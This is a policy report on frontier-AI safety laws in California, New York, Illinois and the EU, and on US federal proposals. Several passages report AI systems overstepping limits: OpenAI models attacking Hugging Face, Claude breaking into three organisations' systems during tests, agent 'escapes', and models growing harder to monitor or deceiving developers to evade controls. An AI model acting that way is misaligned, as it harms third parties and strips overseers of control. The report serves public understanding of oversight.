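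The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, equal to 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. A company can also lower its legal risk by promising less, as it can under deception law.

California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a developer manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission, the state's Attorney General doesn't have to prove that a false claim mattered to consumers. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General. Those employees are likely to be the first to know that a company has skipped a test.

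### What legislators removed

Outside checks were the hardest part of "trust but verify" to get through a legislature. SB 53 didn't require developers to hire outside evaluators when it was introduced. CSIS found that legislators added that requirement in July 2025 and then removed it from the final text. Developers must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

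New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that this version barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban resembled the Seoul promise not to deploy a model that a company couldn't make safe enough, but a court, rather than the company, could have decided which risks were unreasonable.

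Governor Kathy Hochul complained that New York's AI safety bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, against the wishes of the bill's sponsors, who wanted stronger rules.

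New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten version dropped the deployment ban, the duty to use outside evaluators and the whistleblower protections. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

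The sponsors did win some additions to California's text. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the rewritten act, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each of the ten topics, which leaves less room for generalities. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may write further rules and will charge large developers for its costs. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

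No state has passed a shutdown duty since the veto of SB 1047. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills have failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. That partly fits Wildeford's cycle, in which voluntary practice becomes law, although he says legislators may also require more than companies have volunteered. In 2025 California and New York considered requiring more but mostly backed down.

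### Illinois makes outside audits compulsory

Illinois kept the audit duty that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law, SB 315, on Monday 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* also reported that he signed it on the Monday, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives 7 July.

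Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's ten topics almost word for word. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027, and must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

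The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and to any other material the auditor reasonably needs. A developer can impose security rules, such as making auditors read documents on its premises or restricting their notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million if it has already broken the law.

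OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Legislators had amended it to address concerns from Anthropic and others, for instance by clarifying who could act as an auditor and how to protect confidential information. They had also postponed the main duties by a year (Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the audit requirement as "all liability and no standards".

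That criticism is partly right. The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on what a good audit of a frontier developer involves. Auditors must judge whether a developer complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. In the chemical industry, certifying that companies had management systems did not noticeably reduce their pollution or accidents. An Illinois auditor can do somewhat better by checking whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but a company with an undemanding framework could still pass.

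In Illinois, the law also came before the companies' promise, the reverse of the usual order. Pritzker signed the act nearly three months before OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies promised outside audits in the White House accord.

### "Trust but verify" after one year

Critics of SB 53 think it relies too much on trust. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments without any systematic way to check compliance, so the Attorney General has to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The group also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

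Fourteen months after Newsom signed the law, there is little public evidence of how well it works. Large developers send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months, but the summaries are confidential. California will publish its first combined figures on serious incidents in 2027.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, call SB 53 a critical first step. They argue that governments that act too early can lock in bad rules, while those that wait can leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Three of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, one each at Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports.

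Singer and colleagues point out that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed have become real. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They want California to build up its capacity for independent evaluation, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The state still has to settle how detailed a framework must be and how to decide which incident reports matter most.

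The statute's definition of an incident explains the concern about reporting. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When two OpenAI models attacked the platform Hugging Face, the attack alone would not have required a report unless somebody was hurt. OpenAI would also have had to report it if the models had deceived the company to get round its controls in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk, but that is much harder to determine.

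### California starts regulating the auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that could supply some of the missing verification. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only state-registered auditors to check AI companies' compliance with Californian law, according to CalMatters. Mondaq reports that auditors may not review their own earlier work, or use anyone who was responsible for the same matters at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the laws' authors, said that the state couldn't expect industry to "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

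SB 813 lets the state recognise expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

Legislators weakened SB 813 considerably. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have led courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model. Legislators dropped that presumption and later removed a proposed AI safety commission. In a lawsuit over harm by an AI system, an audit is now only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. This is probably roughly how a court would treat a good audit in an ordinary negligence case, and it avoids giving companies legal protection for a weak audit.

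Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order to speed up both laws. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and open the register of auditors in 2027 instead of 2029. Mondaq gives two different dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December.

The order also called for expert advice, by 16 November 2026, on placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies, having them check safety frameworks, requiring reports of loss-of-control events, and creating a government-verified kill switch. The governor who vetoed SB 1047 was therefore again considering a version of its most controversial provision. The incidents of 2026 probably made that easier politically, although the state was still far from enacting a shutdown duty.

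### Why companies keep two documents

Companies accepted SB 53 fairly readily. Anthropic endorsed it and said its requirements largely matched the company's existing practices, while OpenAI and Google didn't oppose it, according to Brookings. Anthropic kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework, and each wrote a separate document to comply with the statute.

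There are good reasons to leave some company commitments voluntary. A voluntary policy can cover dangers that fall outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk, and a company may be more willing to try an ambitious promise if a mistake won't lead to a penalty. If every sentence of a policy were enforceable, lawyers would probably make it shorter and vaguer.

But the arrangement also lets a company put its strongest promises in its voluntary policy, which the state is less likely to enforce. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as written procedures for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could argue that the voluntary policy is part of the framework whatever its title. The Attorney General could also use the ban on misleading statements if a company falsely claimed in public to be following its voluntary policy. Neither argument is certain to succeed, and neither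 would help if the company had openly changed the policy first.

### One standard or a patchwork?

The software industry's main objection to state laws is that companies will have to follow many different sets of rules. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813, arguing that AI auditing was still immature and that California's criteria could drift from international standards. It also warned that giving audits weight in court could make them compulsory in practice. OpenAI belongs to the association but supported both SB 813 and AB 1405. It also wants national safety requirements and, like Google, has stressed the need for federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones.

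Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' laws "substantially harmonized" and, taken together, a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models across the country. Levi and colleagues call the state laws a "patchwork". The main differences are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
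| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

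The objection that separate state laws create a patchwork of rules is weak for frameworks. All three states use the same size thresholds and the same ten topics, which came largely from what leading companies were already publishing. A developer can write one framework with the detail that New York requires, have it audited for Illinois, and report incidents in all three states within 72 hours.

The objection is stronger for audits, because independent reviews are still rare and so there is much less practice to copy. Illinois auditors and Californian verification organisations could therefore develop different ideas of what an audit should cover, and New York's new office could add its own reporting rules. SB 813 reduces this risk by directing the state to let companies reuse audits obtained under substantially similar requirements, although Mondaq notes that acceptance isn't automatic.

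All three state laws also contain an equivalence clause, under which compliance with another rule counts as compliance with the state law. California and New York can accept an equivalent federal rule for incident reporting only. Illinois can accept a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also requires independent audits.

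## How does the EU use a voluntary code inside a binding law?

California, New York and Illinois wrote much of what leading companies were already doing into their statutes, while the European Union paired a law with a voluntary code. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets broad duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how to meet those duties, and companies can choose whether to sign it. The OECD classes the code as a co-regulatory instrument, meaning that industry helps to write it and a law backs it up.

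The arrangement began as a compromise. In November 2023, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy objected to untested legal rules for the large models behind products like ChatGPT. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The European Parliament wanted duties in the law itself, and the final Act includes both.

### The duties and the code

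The code has three chapters. Two are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| What the Act requires | Who must do it | Where the code covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | Every provider, except for some open-source models | Transparency chapter |
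| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Every provider | Copyright chapter |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Every provider | Nowhere, because all providers must fill in a Commission template |
| Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security chapter |

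Systemic risks are dangers of large-scale harm. They include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission is reviewing this threshold, which is a tenth of the one in the American state laws.

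Article 55 states the safety duties so briefly that a company and a regulator could disagree for years about what it means to assess and reduce a systemic risk properly. The code leaves less room for disagreement by setting out specific measures, 40 across its three chapters according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service.

### What a company gains by signing

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't exempt it from any duty. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member countries, judged the code adequate for that purpose. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also says it will mainly check whether they keep their commitments, and that it may treat those commitments as a reason to reduce a fine.

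Under the Act, a company that doesn't sign the code "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Suppose two developers, only one of which has signed, each test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The signatory follows the code's measures and documents its tests in the way the Commission expects. The other developer uses its own method, which may be just as good, but it has to persuade the Commission of that and can expect more requests for information.

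The code creates no binding obligations, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. A signatory that ignores one of its 40 measures has therefore not automatically broken the Act, and any fine would be for failing the duty behind the measure. But the signatory would lose its easiest evidence that it met that duty.

As with the EU's code on hate speech, keeping every commitment doesn't fully protect a company. The Commission made this explicit in July 2026 when it assessed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. It said companies may rely on that code, but following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" (quoted in Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content*).

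The Commission has a stronger option that could change this. Under Article 56, it can approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts with a committee of member countries. The Act doesn't explain what general validity would mean for a company that never signed. On one reading, the code would become the only accepted way to comply, which would make it close to compulsory without a new vote in Parliament. The August 2025 judgement did not give the code general validity.

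The Act also let the Commission write common rules itself if the drafters failed to produce an adequate code in time. This gave companies a good reason to help write the code, since they would probably have had less influence over the Commission's rules. In the economic models of voluntary agreements, firms offer most when they think a law is very likely. Here the law had already passed, so companies could not prevent it by signing.

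### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 that had signed the whole code, though it warns that some signatories may take time to appear on the list. The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere, and European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

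xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it. None of the three Chinese developers in the Future of Life Institute's index (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) is on the list.

Signing the code does not show that a company has a safety framework. The safety chapter applies only to companies that have a model with systemic risk, so other developers can sign the whole code without having to write a framework. Mistral signed the whole code, and the institute found no published safety framework from it in June 2026.

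Meta did accept the labelling code, according to *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026), so it evidently had no objection in principle to signing codes under the Act. More than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by August 2026.

### Promises made while the law was pending

The EU also uses a voluntary initiative, the AI Pact. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says the Pact invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations before they apply. More than 100 organisations signed it in September 2024, a few weeks after the Act entered into force.

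Whittaker's *EU AI Pact* lists three pledges that every signatory made. Each organisation would adopt a strategy for governing AI and work towards complying with the Act. It would identify, "to the extent feasible", which of its AI systems the law was likely to class as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications. It would also teach its staff about AI. Organisations could add further pledges, such as marking AI-generated content so that people could detect it. The pledges were not legally binding.

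These promises are modest, and a company that planned to obey the law would have had to do most of the work anyway. But there was little risk that the pledges would forestall legislation, because the Act was already law. A company that dropped its pledge would still face legal requirements on the same subject later.

The benefit of acting early depended on the law taking effect on time, and part of it was delayed. The rules on marking and labelling AI content took effect on 2 August 2026, so companies that had pledged to do this early were about two years ahead. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start the same day, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This was partly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. An organisation that identified its high-risk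 systems in 2024 will wait more than three years before anyone can penalise a rival that did nothing.

That delay did not affect the duties on models, for which companies already had a finished code to work from. This suggests that independent experts with a tight deadline can sometimes produce usable detail faster than the process for technical standards, although these experts still finished more than two months late.

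### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision during that year as very cooperative. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

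On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its full powers. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and order a company to fix problems. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, whereas California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

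The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. 29 August fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn.

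Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but under Article 91 of the Act a provider "shall supply the information requested" and can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 91*). California's Attorney General has no similar routine for requesting information. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules.

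### The clause about dangerous rivals

The AI Office can also influence how companies read the code, because it chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply it. On 17 July 2026 the taskforce discussed marginal-risk clauses in companies' safety frameworks. These clauses allow a company to change its safety approach if a competitor releases a powerful but possibly unsafe model, on the reasoning that the company's own model would then add little extra danger.

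OpenAI and Anthropic have made parts of their policies depend on what competitors do. The AI Office told the taskforce that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. To use one, a company would need strong evidence and a strict internal procedure, rather than just pointing to a rival.

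No American authority has put a comparable limit on these clauses. California's SB 53 does not restrict the reasons a developer can give for changing its framework. The EU's position is still only guidance, and the AI Office has not settled how a company should prove that a competitor's model is more dangerous than its own. But signatories that rely on such a clause now know that the AI Office, which can investigate them, is sceptical of it.

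### The first likely investigations

The new powers arrived just after a summer of AI security incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, because a testing partner had mistakenly left it with real internet access (KultureGeek, *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, 2026).

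On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers needed to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

The Commission later sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month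 or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

A case would raise the difficult question of whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened during tests. The Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on sale, but Article 55 also covers risks from developing a model with systemic risk. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU's most demanding safety duties would not cover some of the most serious failures so far.

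The EU's process is slower than the US intervention of June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models on the day it received the government's order. By early December, more than four months after the first disclosure, the EU had opened no formal case and fined nobody. But the companies know what the Commission can do and which duties it is enforcing. Anthropic asked for much the same in the United States when it called for a transparent process set out in statute.

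### Does the code go beyond the Act?

Meta refused to sign the code, objecting that it went further than the Act. Andrews reported in July 2025 that other companies had complained more generally that the EU's digital rules were too burdensome. The code's stated purpose is to help providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones".

Any detailed guide to a general duty has to mention things that the duty doesn't. If a law requires drivers to keep a safe distance and a guide recommends two seconds, a careful driver could object that legislators never voted for that figure. The objection matters much less if the driver is allowed to show that another distance is safe.

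The complaint therefore depends on how the AI Office treats companies that use other methods. Some evidence supports Meta. According to Mätzler, the first requests show that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is accurate, the chapters work as a checklist even for companies that rejected them. The boundary between the code and the law was also unclear during the drafting. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that passages on the meaning of systemic risk might fit better in the Commission's guidelines.

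Supporters of the code also have a good argument. Without a code, companies usually face a vague duty and learn what it means when they are fined. The code has also allowed some flexibility. xAI adopted only the chapter it wanted, and the Commission accepted this, although the Act doesn't clearly provide for it. Still, enforcement is only four months old, and a company that wants to comply without following the code has little guidance on what the AI Office will accept.

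### Did the companies write their own rules?

Critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that the companies had too much say in a code meant to restrain them. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite model providers "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice", whereas civil society groups and academics may only "support the process". During the drafting, providers had their own workshops with the experts who led the work. Most other participants commented in writing and attended large online meetings where few people could speak, though the experts could meet anyone who asked.

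Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The leading experts were unpaid. They didn't need the companies' agreement and adopted some rules that many participants opposed. Independent drafting is a stronger check on developers than California's approach, in which each developer writes its own framework.

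Yet the companies had leverage that other participants lacked, because a code that no leading developer signed would have been nearly useless. The experts and the AI Office had to consider from the start what the companies would accept. It is hard to tell how much this changed the text, because the experts signed confidentiality agreements that forbid them to reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission. Members of the European Parliament who had led work on the Act acknowledged intense lobbying but thought the core protections had survived.

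Who checks the results may matter more than who influences the text. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. The AI Office has the legal power to evaluate models and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this, which puts it ahead of the American states on paper. It still needs enough skilled staff to use that power with companies that know far more about their own models than it does.

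The EU expects to review the code at least every two years, so a revision could come by mid-2027. By then, the AI Office will have the companies' replies to its requests, and perhaps the results of its first investigations, which the experts who wrote the 2025 text did not have.

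## What should change when a commitment is written into law?

A legislature that turns company promises into law has to settle questions that the promises left open. It must decide who sets the standard companies must meet, which companies the law covers, who checks them, whether the government may block a release, and how the rules will change as AI improves. Congress has not passed such a law, but three proposals from 2026 differ on these questions.

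The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic has privately offered members of Congress a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A spokesperson said the draft reflected the Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The draft is unpublished, and some of the detail on it comes from a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a shorter framework, the news site MeriTalk reported.

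| | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act, July text | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from existing promises | Testing, safety plans, reports on new models, outside evaluation | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds, protection of model weights, reports on new models, outside audits | Testing by outside experts, disclosure of risks |
| Main addition | Evaluators must report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | Licensed assessors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough | Federal standards, with audits against them before release |
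| Who could halt a model | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The Commerce Secretary | Not specified |
| Effect on state laws | Overrides some of them | Bars new state duties in three areas | Not mentioned |

Neither bill would make companies keep the hardest of their Seoul promises, to hold back a model whose risks they can't reduce enough. The FRONTIER Act would only make developers describe how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Both bills would let public authorities halt a model, but only when the danger is imminent.

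### Should companies write their own standard?

State laws in California, New York and Illinois enforce whatever a company has written in its own safety framework. The best reason to do this is that developers know their models better than anyone in government, and nobody has a tested standard to use instead. If a legislature prescribes a test that turns out to be useless, companies may have to keep running it for years. CSIS notes that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same priorities, so this approach may well spread.

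The drawback is that a company can make compliance easier by promising less. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and another promises only to weigh the danger before release. If both release such a model, the first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which criticised SB 53 for relying too much on trust, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers should advise on the rules but a government body should set them. ARI points out that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments, and that no outside standard prevented this.

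The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Large developers would follow their own frameworks, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for them. The very largest developers would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their safety practices are adequate.

The bill's test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes on a simple reading. Few people, however, would accept a 1% chance of a disaster that size. The Under Secretary could require stricter assessments, but the definition gives a company with a profitable product a good argument for taking large risks.

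The bill also leaves a gap in enforcement because it lists no penalty for inadequate safety practices. It would penalise a developer that refuses an assessment, withholds records or ignores an assessor's report, but the developer need only state what it has done or intends to do about the assessor's recommendations. The Under Secretary could write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

A minimum standard for all companies is probably the best available option, because it removes much of the reward for weak promises and still lets companies go further. It would achieve little if the regulator required companies to discuss topics instead of running tests.

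### Which models should the law cover?

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used far less, according to a Chinese news report on his post (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). The laws therefore do not cover some of the most capable models on sale, though legislators wrote them for such models.

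A single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But duties tied to a particular model, such as publishing a report at release, don't apply to models below the threshold. Kaplan also wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation Anthropic used, so a regulator can't rely on public estimates to tell which models a law covers.

The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 both add the computation used in pretraining to that used in later training. A developer first pretrains a model on a large body of text and then trains it further, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

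Neither definition mentions the computation used to create training data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that developers now gain a lot of capability from synthetic data and from distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can stay below the threshold while inheriting much of the larger model's ability. The FRONTIER Act deals with distillation only in government orders to halt a model, which also cover later models that learned substantially from the halted model's outputs.

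Better training methods also weaken any fixed threshold. If they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model trained three years from now with just under 10^26 operations will match one that would need about 8 × 10^26 today. A regulator would then want to lower the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary only to raise it. This protects small companies from an ambitious regulator, but it also means that only Congress could bring efficient new models within the Act.

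Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. To exclude smaller companies, the rules would cover only developers that also have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Spending is a useful test because it doesn't depend on how a company trains its models, and accountants can check it.

The details of a spending test affect which laboratories it covers. Anthropic's test would cover a laboratory that has spent $8 billion over three years but has nothing to sell yet, because either high revenue or high spending is enough. The FRONTIER Act's "large" tier requires both, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending over three years, so this laboratory would have only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer. SB 53's heavier duties also depend on revenue, so they would not apply to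 it either.

A threshold based on capability would target the danger most directly. Anthropic thinks one may be needed eventually, and its earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* included evaluation results among its criteria. But test results depend on the tester. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that a tester with a fixed computing budget runs out of compute first on the longest tasks, so the result can understate what the model can do. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to keep its testing budget small. METR researchers also find that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

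Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies use it, along with other measurements, to set shared limits on their progress. Kaplan objected that loss misses everything a model learns afterwards. IT之家 reports figures from his post that show the problem. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic uses internally.

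| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. It might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan prefers a mix of measures, including benchmarks of the finished model and tests of whether it can evade monitoring.

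A statute would probably work best if a company's spending determined whether it must test its models, and the test results determined which models need strict safeguards. Legislators could keep a compute threshold as a backstop, but it shouldn't be the only way to trigger the law's requirements.

### Who should check, and who chooses them?

A law could require outside audits so that the public doesn't have to trust what companies report about themselves. The argument for waiting is that few organisations can do the audits. Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", and warns that developers may shop around for the least demanding evaluator. Its June framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Under the draft bill that CNA describes, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department,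 and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter. Assessors would need a licence and would have to report at least every six months. They could lose the licence if a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected and they hadn't warned about the problem. In return, the Act would shield them from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by their wilful misconduct. Few firms would want to assess a product that could kill thousands of people without such protection, but it leaves the fear of losing the licence as the main thing keeping assessors careful. A regulator with only two or three assessors might be reluctant to revoke a licence.

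ARI would have the government do the assessments first, then hand them to approved private firms once a market for assessments exists. This avoids developers shopping for a lenient evaluator, but public agencies would have to hire scarce experts.

Another option is to place evaluators inside the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation requiring evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic had already promised this voluntarily in September, and OpenAI then made a similar promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators quite that much access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. These voluntary commitments help legislators find out which limits companies insist on before they write the duty.

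### Should the government be able to block a release?

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

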